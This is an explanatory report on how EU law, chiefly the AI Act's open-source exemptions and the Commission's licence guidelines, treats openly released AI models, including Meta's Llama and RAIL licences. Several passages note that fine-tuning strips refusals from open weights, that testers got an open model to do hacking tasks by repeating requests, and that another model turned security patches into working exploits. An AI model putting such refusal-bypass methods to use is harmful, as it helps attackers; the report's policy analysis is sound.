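# Defining open release in law: open-source exemptions and frontier AI models

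## Open models, licences and EU product rules

Two recent European Union laws regulate openly released software more lightly than other software. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for developers of AI models and AI systems, but exempts developers of some open models from part of these duties. The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as routers and phone apps, but excludes open-source software that nobody supplies in the course of a business. To apply either exemption, a developer or regulator has to decide what counts as open. Programmers settled most of that question for ordinary software decades ago, but the question has returned with AI models because a developer can publish some parts of a model and withhold others.

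### The parts of a model

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The architecture determines which operations happen and in what order. The numbers these operations apply to the input are the model's parameters, usually called weights. During training, a program runs enormous amounts of text through the network and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network predicts the text well. Moonshot AI offers the 2.8 trillion parameters of *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a Chinese model, for download under the company's own licence.

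Besides the weights, a model involves two kinds of code. A fairly short program runs the finished model, while a much larger body of code collects and filters the data and trains the model. Developers more often keep the training and data code private. The training data are the texts, images and other material the model learned from. Documentation is everything written to explain the model, such as a technical report or a "model card" listing its intended uses and test scores.

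A model is only one part of the product most people use. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters plus architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a GPT model. The distinction matters legally because the AI Act places separate duties on model providers and system providers. But the boundary is unclear, because existing definitions don't mark it well. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, along with the academic literature, and concluded that definitions of "AI model" are sparse and often rely on the definition of "AI system".

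Open-source software depends on source code, the text that programmers write and read. Anyone with the source code can study how the program works, change it, and build it again. A free and open-source licence permits anyone to access, use, modify and redistribute the work. Someone with both the code and the licence can do nearly everything the original author could.

An open-weight model is a model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, whatever the licence says and whether or not the training data is public. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model and can change its behaviour by training it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. They cannot rebuild the model from the weights alone, and they cannot tell from the weights which texts the developer used or filtered out. Weights therefore fall between source code and a compiled program, because they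 are far easier to modify than a compiled program but about as hard to read.

People disagree about how much more a developer must publish before the model counts as "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a separate one for AI. It calls for the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system, but accepts "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data in place of the data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining disagreement. Some argue that data are the functional equivalent of source code, since the weights encode statistical properties of the data. Others answer that privacy, licensing and consent often rule out full release.

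Few well-known releases meet even the softer standard. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). Most fuller releases come from public and non-profit bodies. A Swiss public consortium published the weights, data and training code of a national model, and the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, has done much the same with its own models. Even with these materials, most people who download a model lack the computing power to rebuild it.

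### Why lawmakers favour open release, and why it worries them

One argument for open release is that some safety research is possible only with access to the weights, including work inside the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from mid-2026, also lists practical benefits. A hospital or a ministry can adapt an open-weight model to its own task and run it on its own machines without sending data back to the developer. The developer cannot later alter or retire that copy.

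The argument about independence rests mainly on that last property. A customer who reaches a closed model through the developer's servers depends on the developer's prices, terms and continued existence, and few companies can afford to train such models. Open release gives smaller firms something to build on and gives buyers an alternative. Governments have acted on this reasoning. France, for example, paid for the development of scikit-learn, a widely used open-source library for machine learning, partly in the name of digital sovereignty. Smith and colleagues caution, based on the history of open source, that dominant firms can also use selective openness to entrench themselves, by steering standards and drawing value from volunteers' work.

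The European Commission justifies the AI Act's exemption for open models on the grounds that they support research and innovation and that their openness already provides transparency. The second reason is weaker, because it holds only to the extent that the developer has published informative material. Weights let outsiders test what a model does but reveal little about how the developer made it. Providing that information is a large part of the purpose of the documentation duties.

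The worry is that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. The developer of a closed model can monitor use, filter requests, ban a user, repair a weakness when someone finds it, or withdraw the model, because the model runs on machines that the developer controls. Once the weights are public, copies spread to private computers, and the developer cannot recall them. The remaining safeguard is refusal training, which adjusts the weights so that the model declines harmful requests. But anyone who holds the weights can adjust them again by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies. AISI overcame some refusals without fine-tuning. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some hacking tasks, the testers repeated the request a few times until it complied.

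Software makers often publish the code of a security fix some time before users receive the update. In a result from October 2026, GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, turned such fixes for Firefox into working one-click attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The result appears in *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI.

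Defenders of open release reply that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm that openness adds to what people can already do with closed models and older tools. Closed models are also widely available, and people misuse them at scale. Smith and colleagues report recent work that attributes many harms more to capability and availability than to openness. This is a good argument against treating every open model as a hazard, but it is weaker for the most capable models, where a closed developer's monitoring and bans may be the main safeguard against misuse.

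### How far open models trail closed ones

Both arguments depend on how good the downloadable models are, and in late 2026 the best of them are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models from different years on a single index and measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the leading open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows between releases and drops when new weights appear; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The comparison excludes private models, so open-weight models are probably further behind the strongest model inside any laboratory.

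Other measurements mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months across general capabilities in May 2026, about seven months on a test of visual reasoning in September, and six to seven months on hacking in October. AISI, testing earlier models, put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The American government's evaluator, CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.

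Timing explains part of the spread, since all of these tests came before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and the choice of test explains another part. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main index so that 60% of it uses private questions or withheld answers, which developers cannot train on. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The company also changed several of the tasks, so the secrecy of the questions may account for only some of the increase. The 12-point figure understated the gap for models people could download, because it was based on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released. The best models with released weights scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, at 58.

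Three months is thus the shortest current estimate of the lag between closed and open models, and about six months is a safer guess for hacking. Either way, lawmakers face much the same problem. If the lag holds, a capability that first appears behind a company's access controls will be available for anyone to download, without those controls, within about six months. AISI treats the lag as time for network defenders to prepare.

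### How EU product law assigns duties

EU product law attaches duties to placing a product on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. A toy maker can build whatever it likes, but before offering a toy for sale in the EU, it must check the toy against the safety rules, draw up the required documents and put its name on the product. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act apply the same scheme to models and software.

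Under the AI Act, a model's provider owes the duties for it. A provider develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Companies outside the EU can be providers too. The European Commission counts offering a model for download as placing it on the market, along with offering it through cloud services or paid API access. A laboratory in Beijing that posts a model's weights on a public website can therefore owe duties under the Act even if it has no office or paying customers in Europe.

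The duties relevant to open models apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks and which others can build into many systems. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video and took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Releasing a model openly can exempt its provider from some of these duties, but not if the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

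People who modify someone else's model rarely become providers. The European Commission's threshold is a modification that uses more than one-third of the computing used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, as does fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. The law therefore still applies mainly to the original developer, who no longer controls the copies.

The articles of an EU regulation are binding law. The recitals, numbered paragraphs printed before the articles, give the legislators' reasons. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that recitals have no binding force and cannot justify departing from the articles. This matters for open models because the AI Act's article on the exemption lists what the licence must allow and what the developer must publish, while the warning that a monetised model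 loses the exemption is in a recital.

Commission guidance ranks below the text of both laws and is not binding. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the laws with authority. The Commission published guidelines on general-purpose models under the AI Act on 18 July 2025 and guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. It bases its enforcement of the AI Act on its own guidelines, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. A developer who reads the Act differently may be right, but would have to go to court to establish that. The guidelines on general-purpose models apply only to the AI Act, so a release that counts as open under them needs a separate assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act.

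Lawmakers who exempt open releases have to decide whether a release is open, whether it is commercial, and whether the model is too capable to be exempt. Openness depends on which parts the developer must publish and what the licence must let other people do with them. A company can give weights away and still earn money from hosting, support or its users' data, and EU product law has long covered goods that businesses supply free of charge. The AI Act has tests for all three. The Cyber Resilience Act has tests for openness and commercial activity, but it sets no level of capability above which open-source software loses its lighter treatment.

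## What the AI Act excuses an open model from

The AI Act has four open-source exceptions. Article 2(12) covers AI systems, Article 25(4) covers components that other companies build into high-risk systems, and Articles 53(2) and 54(6) cover general-purpose models. All four require a free and open-source licence, but they remove different duties, and a release that qualifies for one can still gain almost nothing.

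### Open AI systems

Under Article 2(12), the most broadly worded exemption, the Act "does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences", with three large exceptions. The Act still applies to practices that Article 5 bans, such as social scoring. It also applies to high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, education and law enforcement, and safety components of products such as medical devices. Finally, it applies to systems under Article 50, such as chatbots and image generators, whose providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI or mark the output as AI-generated.

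A company that publishes a CV-screening program under an open licence therefore has the same risk management, data governance and documentation duties as a company that sells one. This leaves the exemption to cover mostly spam filters, recommendation tools and AI in video games. In the Linux Foundation Europe guide *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, Osborne (2025) points out that providers of such systems have no duties under the Act anyway, so the exemption is irrelevant to them. The law firm Orrick likewise concludes in *The EU AI Act* (2024) that the exemption has "little practical effect".

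Article 2(12) does lift some duties for open systems. One is the Article 4 duty, which requires every provider of an AI system, whatever the risk, to support AI literacy among its staff. Two others arise under Article 6(3), which lets a provider treat a system in a high-risk field as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk. The provider must then document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. Article 2(12) appears to lift both duties for open systems, because a system that meets the Article 6(3) test is by definition not high-risk. If so, authorities would have no record of which open systems in high-risk fields their developers had judged not to be high-risk.

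Article 2(12) does not mention models. On most readings, a developer who posts only weights has published a model, not a system, and so has to rely on the exceptions for models. This distinction can also help the developer, because the high-risk duties apply to systems. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, suggest that researchers could therefore publish only the model, but warn that this gives limited legal certainty. Adding a demonstration page may be enough to turn the model into a system.

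### Components of high-risk systems

A company that builds a high-risk system often uses software from other suppliers. Article 25(4) requires those suppliers to make a written agreement with the company, setting out the information, technical access and help it needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers who make a component available to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt. Recital 89 says the Act should not impose such duties on open developers, but should encourage them to write model cards and data sheets.

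This exception spares ordinary open-source programmers, such as volunteers who maintain a library for reading medical images, from negotiating with every device maker that downloads their code. But it does not cover general-purpose AI models. Read literally, the Act requires a laboratory that posts a language model online to have a written agreement with any company that builds the model into a hiring tool, even if the laboratory has never heard of the company. The laboratory could argue that posting weights on a public website is not "supplying" them to anyone. That argument is hard to reconcile with the text, because open components would not have needed an exception if public posting never counted as supply.

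### General-purpose models

Article 53 sets four main duties for providers of general-purpose models and lifts two of them for open models. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, and Article 54(6) lifts that duty too. Under both articles, the licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution, and the provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. According to recital 103, a provider that charges for the model should not benefit. A model with systemic risk does not qualify.

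| Duty | What the provider has to do | Open model without systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | Record how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give the record to authorities on request | Falls away |
| Information for downstream developers, Article 53(1)(b) | Explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build it into AI systems | Falls away |
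| EU representative, Article 54 | If based outside the EU, appoint someone inside it to check compliance and deal with the AI Office | Falls away |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Identify and respect rightholders' opt-outs from text and data mining | Remains |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Publish a sufficiently detailed summary, using the AI Office's template | Remains |
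| Cooperation, Article 53(3) | Cooperate with the Commission and national authorities as necessary | Remains |
| Written agreement, Article 25(4) | Agree on information and access with providers of high-risk systems that use the model | Remains, but starts in December 2027 at the earliest |

The two kinds of documentation would reveal different things. *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026) goes through the annexes that list their contents. The file for authorities describes the model's design and training methods, how the provider obtained and selected the data, how much computing power it used, and how much energy the model consumes. The file for downstream developers is more practical. It explains how the model works with other software and hardware and what inputs and outputs it can handle, and it gives some information on the training data.

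An open release covers much of the documentation that the AI Act requires for those who build on a model, since the provider has to publish information on architecture and use. It covers far less of the documentation required for authorities. A provider can meet the wording of Article 53(2) by publishing the weights, a description of the architecture and instructions for running the model, without disclosing how it trained or tested the model.

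### The reasons in the recitals

In recital 102, the legislators write that openly licensed software and data, including models, can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. Kazeeva supports the economic claim with a 2021 report for the European Commission, which estimated that open source contributed between €65 billion and €95 billion to the European economy in 2018. The report covers conventional open-source software and hardware, and its findings may not apply to models that few people can rebuild.

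The same recital treats a general-purpose model as highly transparent if its provider publishes the weights and the information on architecture and use. This is the justification for dropping the documentation duties, since outsiders can supposedly find the information themselves. Recital 104 limits the argument. Open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The recital also does not treat transparency as a sufficient reason to excuse providers of models with systemic risk from their obligations.

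Open release need not reveal more about how a model was trained and tested, yet the Act removes the duty to document both. The Act treats copyright differently, perhaps because rightholders need the information to enforce their claims, but the recital does not explain why authorities have less need for the information about training and testing.

The case for dropping the EU representative is weaker still. Recital 104 refers only to transparency requirements, and having a representative is not obviously one of them. The representative's job of checking the technical documentation and keeping a copy for ten years makes no sense once the documentation is no longer required. But a representative also checks whether the provider has met its other duties, and is the AI Office's contact inside the EU. A foreign provider of an open model must still have a copyright policy and publish a training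 summary, but it doesn't have to appoint anyone in the EU to answer for them.

### How the exemption came about

The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not address general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the European Parliament was working on its amendments, and members added rules for what they called foundation models. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its text exempted open-source AI components but not foundation models, whose developers would have had the same duties under any licence.

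Kazeeva dates the open-source exemption to the final negotiations in December 2023, and suggests that its late arrival may explain why the Act does not define its terms. But the idea was older. *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), published in May by Open Future, a European think tank that works on the digital commons, had already examined how Parliament's committees treated open source. In December, negotiators extended the exemption to general-purpose models.

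The AI Act's negotiators first had to settle whether to regulate foundation models at all. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Two European developers, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had lobbied for lighter rules, and Mistral was then giving away the weights of its first model. The legislators remained divided on the question until the end of the negotiations.

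The legislators reached a deal on 9 December. It kept binding duties but split them into tiers, with basic transparency and copyright duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those with systemic risk. It exempted open models from most of the basic tier. Five days later, Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) welcomed the tiers, which resembled a proposal that Open Future had made with open-source developers that year, but criticised the exemption. Well-run open-source projects already document their work, so the exemption saves a conscientious developer very little effort. But it lets developers document open models less well than closed ones, which rewards companies that adopt open licences "while violating their spirit". Open Future wanted the legislators to keep the exemption for AI systems and drop it for models.

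The final text kept the exemption for open models but changed how it works. Under the December draft, the Regulation did not apply to these models, except for the copyright policy, the training summary and the duties for systemic risk. Under the final text, the Regulation does apply, and the exemption removes only the duties it names. Open models must therefore still cooperate with the Commission, a duty the draft would have removed. The change also meant that the duty to appoint an EU representative needed a separate exception.

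### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. It left Articles 2(12), 53 and 54 unchanged, so providers of open general-purpose models keep the same relief from documentation. Its amendments to Articles 25(4) and 5 both make openness slightly less valuable.

The Omnibus amends Article 25(4) so that the duty to make a written agreement with providers of high-risk systems expressly covers suppliers of an "AI model". The earlier wording listed systems, tools, services, components and processes, which left some room to argue that a model was none of these. The exception for open components is unchanged. A narrow open model, such as one that detects tumours in scans, should still qualify as a component, because the exception excludes only general-purpose models by name. For an open general-purpose model,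 the amendment confirms a duty that its provider will struggle to meet. The Omnibus also makes breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or a percentage of turnover. Most of the high-risk rules, including this one, now start in December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for products.

From 2 December 2026, the amended Article 5 bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Article 2(12) does not exempt systems that fall under Article 5, so every new ban there automatically applies to open systems. A system is covered if such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards, even if the provider did not intend the misuse.

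An open image generator with a filter that users can switch off in the settings could well fall under this ban. It is less clear whether the ban applies when users have to retrain the model to remove its safeguards, since that may count as a significant modification. When misuse comes to light, the provider also has to take corrective measures. The legislators accept in a recital that the measures a provider can reasonably take depend on how it released the system, and they give open-source releases as an example.

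### Too small to help, or too easy to abuse

Some critics say that the exemption is too small to help open developers, and some say that its vague terms invite abuse. Kazeeva makes both complaints: she finds the exemption very limited in scope, and expects the lack of a definition to encourage "openish" models that are open only in part. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, makes both complaints too. They seem to conflict, since a small exemption gives developers little reason to abuse it.

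Open Future's argument shows how both can be true. The exemption is worth more to a less open developer. A non-profit that already publishes its data, code and training records saves only the work of putting them into the required form and keeping them up to date, while a company that wants to keep its training methods private avoids disclosing them at all.

The complaint about size is most convincing for Article 2(12), which excuses very little. Wernick and Meding make a similar case for university researchers. They read the Act's separate exception for scientific research as covering in-house use of a model but not its publication. Uploading a model to a public repository may then count as placing it on the market, and an open licence removes only some of the obligations that follow. They worry that cautious university lawyers will advise against publishing. They also concede that research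 organisations are an unlikely target for enforcement, and few university groups train models large enough to count as general-purpose. A non-EU university that does train one benefits from not having to pay for an EU representative.

The complaint about abuse fits Article 53(2) better, though the vague wording is also a risk for a company that relies on the exemption. Orrick notes that the lack of a definition gives the European Commission some flexibility in interpreting "open-source", and the Commission can now fine a provider whose reading it rejects. A company that falsely calls its model open also has limited gains, since it only avoids preparing two sets of documents and perhaps appointing a representative. It does not avoid any duty to test the model for dangerous capabilities or reduce the risks, because the Act imposes those duties only for models with systemic risk, which cannot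 use the exemption.

The most important thing such a company could keep off the record is probably its model's training compute. The technical documentation must include this figure, which also triggers the presumption of systemic risk. The Act relies on providers to notify the Commission when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP. A closed provider that reports nothing must still keep a file that the AI Office can check, while an open provider whose model is below the threshold need not. Any provider whose model is above the threshold must keep the file, but if it wrongly relies on the exemption and keeps none, the AI Office has no record of training compute to check whether the model qualifies.

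## Which licences and disclosures make a model open under the AI Act

The exemption for general-purpose models requires a "free and open-source licence", which the AI Act does not define. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a test for the licence (paragraphs 76 to 84) and a test for publication (paragraphs 90 to 92). A provider also loses the exemption if it charges money for the model or requires personal data in exchange.

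### The four rights

The Commission understands "licence" broadly, as permission to do things with the model on stated terms. It describes free and open-source licensing as a use of copyright to spread a model widely and encourage others to develop it. That description fits software better than models, because a training program produces the weights and copyright normally requires a human author. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, so developers often write model licences as contracts as well, which users accept by downloading or using the model.

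A licence has to grant the four rights that Article 53(2) names: access, use, modification and distribution. If one is missing, the provider cannot use the exemption.

Access means that anyone interested can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions. The provider may still verify users' identity, or take other reasonable safety and security measures, if these do not discriminate unfairly. The Commission gives discrimination based on a person's country of origin as an example.

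The right of use means that the provider will not rely on its intellectual property to restrict what people do with the model or to charge them for it. Paragraph 80 permits two kinds of restriction. A licence can require users to credit the author, and to apply the same or comparable terms when they pass on the model or anything derived from it. The right of modification means that anyone can alter the model without payment or other restrictions. For open-weight models, this mostly means fine-tuning.

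Distribution means that people who obtain the model can pass it on, usually if they credit the author and keep the copyright notice. They should also be able to release modified versions under different terms, including closed commercial ones, unless the licence contains the "same terms" condition that paragraph 80 permits. Both main types of open-source licence therefore qualify. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT let a company build a closed product from open code, while copyleft licences such as the GPL require anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it open.

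The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to non-commercial or research-only use, such as Meta placed on its first LLaMA model in early 2023;
- bans on distributing the model or its components;
- limits based on the number of users, such as a duty to obtain another licence above a certain number of monthly users;
- requirements to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

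The list is illustrative, so other terms can also disqualify a licence. All four examples are restrictions a company might use to protect its business, but the Commission treats restrictions intended for safety differently.

### Meta's Llama licence

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) begins by granting a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, distribute and modify the open-weight Llama 4 models. That grant alone would come close to passing the Commission's test, but the conditions that follow restrict it.

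The best-known condition denies all rights under the licence to any company that, together with its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the model's release. Such a company must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse at its sole discretion. The clause dates back to Llama 2, and Fortune (2023) reported it on the day that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented that model as open source. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* also contains it.

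This clause is almost exactly the Commission's example of a user limit. On the Commission's reading, it is enough to disqualify every version of the licence that contains it. Meta could argue that the clause is milder because it counts users only once, at the release date. A start-up that later passes 700 million users keeps its rights, and only a handful of companies were ever above that number. But the Commission describes access and modification as rights of "anyone", and it sets no minimum number of people a licence must exclude before it fails to qualify.

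The exclusion of EU users is in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, a separate document that the licence incorporates. It applies to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta does not grant the licence's basic rights in these models to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025 are multimodal, so the exclusion covers them. The same wording has no effect on Llama 3.3. When ptrdvn, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, asked about it in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, Meta's account replied that the 70-billion-parameter model was text only.

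Meta has enforced the exclusion by restricting downloads. In *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, Durner found that the Hugging Face pages for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models carried a notice that Meta had disallowed access in the EU.

People in the EU may still use products that others build with these models. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based elsewhere can sell such a product in the EU and have developers in its EU office work on it. A company in Boston may therefore fine-tune Llama 4 and sell the result to a Lyon start-up's customers, although the start-up may not fine-tune the model for them itself. This makes the exclusion hard to defend as a safety measure, and the exclusion closely resembles the Commission's example of discrimination by country of origin. It also removes all four rights, because Meta withholds from EU developers the clause that grants those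 rights.

The acceptable use policy also limits what everyone else may do with Llama. For instance, users may not generate fake reviews or operate critical infrastructure with it, and they must tell end users about the known dangers of their AI system. Meta says an electricity company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid, even with government certification. The Commission might accept that ban as a safety restriction. The ban on fake reviews is harder to classify that way, because fake reviews cheat consumers but rarely endanger public safety.

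Meta may also be able to change the list. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* refers users to a web page for "the most recent copy", which suggests that someone who downloaded the model under one set of restrictions could later face another. That would be hard to reconcile with the guarantee in paragraph 80 that the provider will not use its rights to restrict use.

Meta's attribution rules are stricter than the usual duty to keep a copyright notice. Anyone who distributes a product containing Llama must prominently display "Built with Llama". If a developer trains a different model on text generated by Llama and distributes that model, its name must begin with "Llama", even if it contains none of Meta's weights. Meta's earlier licences, for Llama 2 and Llama 3, prohibited training other models on their output. The Commission accepts attribution as a licence condition, but its typical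 example is crediting the author, so requiring developers to put "Llama" in the names of their own models may go too far.

Another clause ends the Llama licence of anyone who brings a lawsuit, against Meta or anyone else, claiming that Llama or its output infringes their rights. For example, a publisher that sued Meta over its books would lose the right to use Llama. Apache 2.0 has a narrower clause that withdraws only patent rights, and only from people who bring patent claims. The guidelines do not discuss such clauses.

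In its FAQ, Meta answers the question of whether Llama is open source by saying that the models come under "a bespoke commercial license", without calling them open source. Critics object to how Meta has advertised the models elsewhere. In a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, they accuse Meta of open-washing, which means calling a model open while withholding rights or materials that openness is taken to require.

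Failing the test has had few practical consequences for Meta so far. Without the exemption, it must prepare both sets of documentation, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Appointing an EU representative should not be a burden either, since Meta already has an Irish company, the licensor for European users. Meta also released a newer model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0 instead of the Llama licence in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

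### Restrictions on dangerous uses

Paragraph 80 allows no restrictions on use except those that secure attribution and comparable distribution terms. In paragraph 84, however, the Commission writes that a licence must "generally permit use for any purpose" but may contain "specific, safety-oriented terms". These can restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, but they must be proportionate to the risk and rest on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular groups of users. A ban on using a model to design nerve agents would disqualify a licence under paragraph 80 but not under paragraph 84.

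The drafting history probably explains the conflict. In April 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, published an earlier version of the guidelines in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. In that version, conditions on use "may only serve" to secure credit for the provider and comparable terms of distribution, with no exception for safety. The final guidelines kept this strict rule almost unchanged and added paragraph 84 after it. Paragraph 84 is best read as an exception to paragraph 80, because otherwise it would have no effect.

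The Court of Justice is less certain to accept the exception. Recital 102 of the Act mentions credit and comparable terms as conditions that a free and open-source licence may impose, and does not mention safety. But it does not say these are the only permissible conditions; the AI Office added the word "only". Until a case reaches the Court, providers can expect the Commission to follow paragraph 84.

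The exception also refers only to restrictions on usage, while paragraph 81 allows no restrictions on modification. A developer might well want to forbid people from fine-tuning away a model's refusals, since this is how most safeguards on open weights fail. The guidelines don't clearly permit such a term, because it restricts modification.

Paragraph 84 matters most for Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). These give users broad rights to use, modify and share a model, but with a list of forbidden uses. Anyone who passes the model on has to include the same list in their terms. The international research collaboration BigScience released the language model BLOOM under such a licence in 2022, and the image generator Stable Diffusion came out under a similar one a month later.

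The BLOOM licence's access and modification terms cause little difficulty, and the duty to pass on its list of forbidden uses resembles the "same or comparable terms" that paragraph 80 permits. Whether the licence qualifies as open depends on what the list forbids. A ban on exploiting minors should pass easily. The ban on fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights should probably pass too, because it protects fundamental rights and describes the forbidden use fairly precisely.

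BLOOM's licence also forbids using the model to give medical advice. Bad medical advice can kill people, so the risk is serious enough, but a complete ban may be disproportionate. It covers even tools that doctors have tested and a regulator has approved, and the AI Act allows AI in medical devices subject to safeguards. The ban on uses in law enforcement, immigration and asylum raises the same problem, and a police force could also argue that it unfairly targets one category of user. The ban on using the model to "disparage" others is even harder to justify, because it is vague and covers much ordinary criticism.

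The guidelines do not address licences that combine acceptable restrictions with one that goes too far. Under the Commission's general rule, a licence fails if any of the four rights is missing. By the same logic, a provider could lose the exemption over a single disproportionate restriction. A provider that wants to restrict some uses and keep the exemption would do better to prohibit a few plainly dangerous uses than to adopt a standard RAIL list.

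The Open Source Initiative would reject even the short list. Its definition of open-source software forbids discrimination against persons, groups or fields of endeavour, so a licence cannot prohibit the use of a program in business or genetic research. Its definition of open-source AI also requires that people can use a system for any purpose without asking permission.

One reason for this rule is that it makes software easier to combine. A commercial product may contain hundreds of open-source components, and companies can combine them with little legal work because none of the licences limits the purpose. If each component had its own list of forbidden uses, someone would have to check every list and resolve the conflicts. Vague terms make this harder. One licence for a set of JavaScript tools requires that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil", and several open-source projects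 refuse to include code under it because it is unclear what it forbids. Opponents of use restrictions also argue that criminals ignore licences, so the terms restrict only honest users, and that developers should not decide which lawful activities other people may pursue.

Supporters of RAIL answer that models have a wider range of uses than ordinary programs. The developer of an accounting program has largely decided what it is for, but the same language model can draft a school lesson or a fraudulent email. After release, the licence is one of the few controls the developer has left. It also gives the developer a legal claim against harmful uses that the law does not yet address. Some developers would not release their weights if they had to allow every use.

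Licence restrictions probably do little to prevent the misuse that worries governments most, because breaching a contract will not deter someone planning a cyberattack. They are more useful against identifiable companies, such as an employer that wants to screen job applicants by personality. The Act gives two reasons for the exemption, transparency and innovation. The Commission's compromise is consistent with transparency, because a ban on medical advice hides nothing from outsiders. It fits less well with innovation, because such a ban prevents people from building lawful medical products.

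### What the provider has to publish

The publication test is easier to pass. Under paragraph 91, the provider must publish the weights and the information on architecture and usage in a format and level of detail that let others access, use, modify and distribute the model. A provider would therefore fail if it published its weights in an encrypted file that only its own app could open.

The Commission sets a minimum only for the information on usage. This information must cover the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and its limitations. It should also describe what a developer needs to build the model into an AI system, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools, and suitable settings for the intended uses where these matter. A good model card and a program for running the model would cover most of this. The program's code also reveals most of the architecture,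 because it has to perform the model's operations in the right order.

Providers can meet these disclosure requirements without being very candid. A statement that the model works in twelve languages and sometimes makes factual errors might satisfy the wording on capabilities and limitations, though the Commission could object that it is not specific enough.

A model can qualify as open under the Act without the release of its training data or training code. The consultancy inno3 calls this definition minimalist because it does not guarantee that others can access the training data or reproduce the model in practice.

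Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, said that Meta had released Muse Glimmer under a true open-source licence. She said the model was still not fully open source, because Meta had released only the weights and not the training data, code and other components (Saini, 2026, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*). The AI Act does not require the training data or code for a model to count as open, so Meta would only have to add adequate information on architecture and usage.

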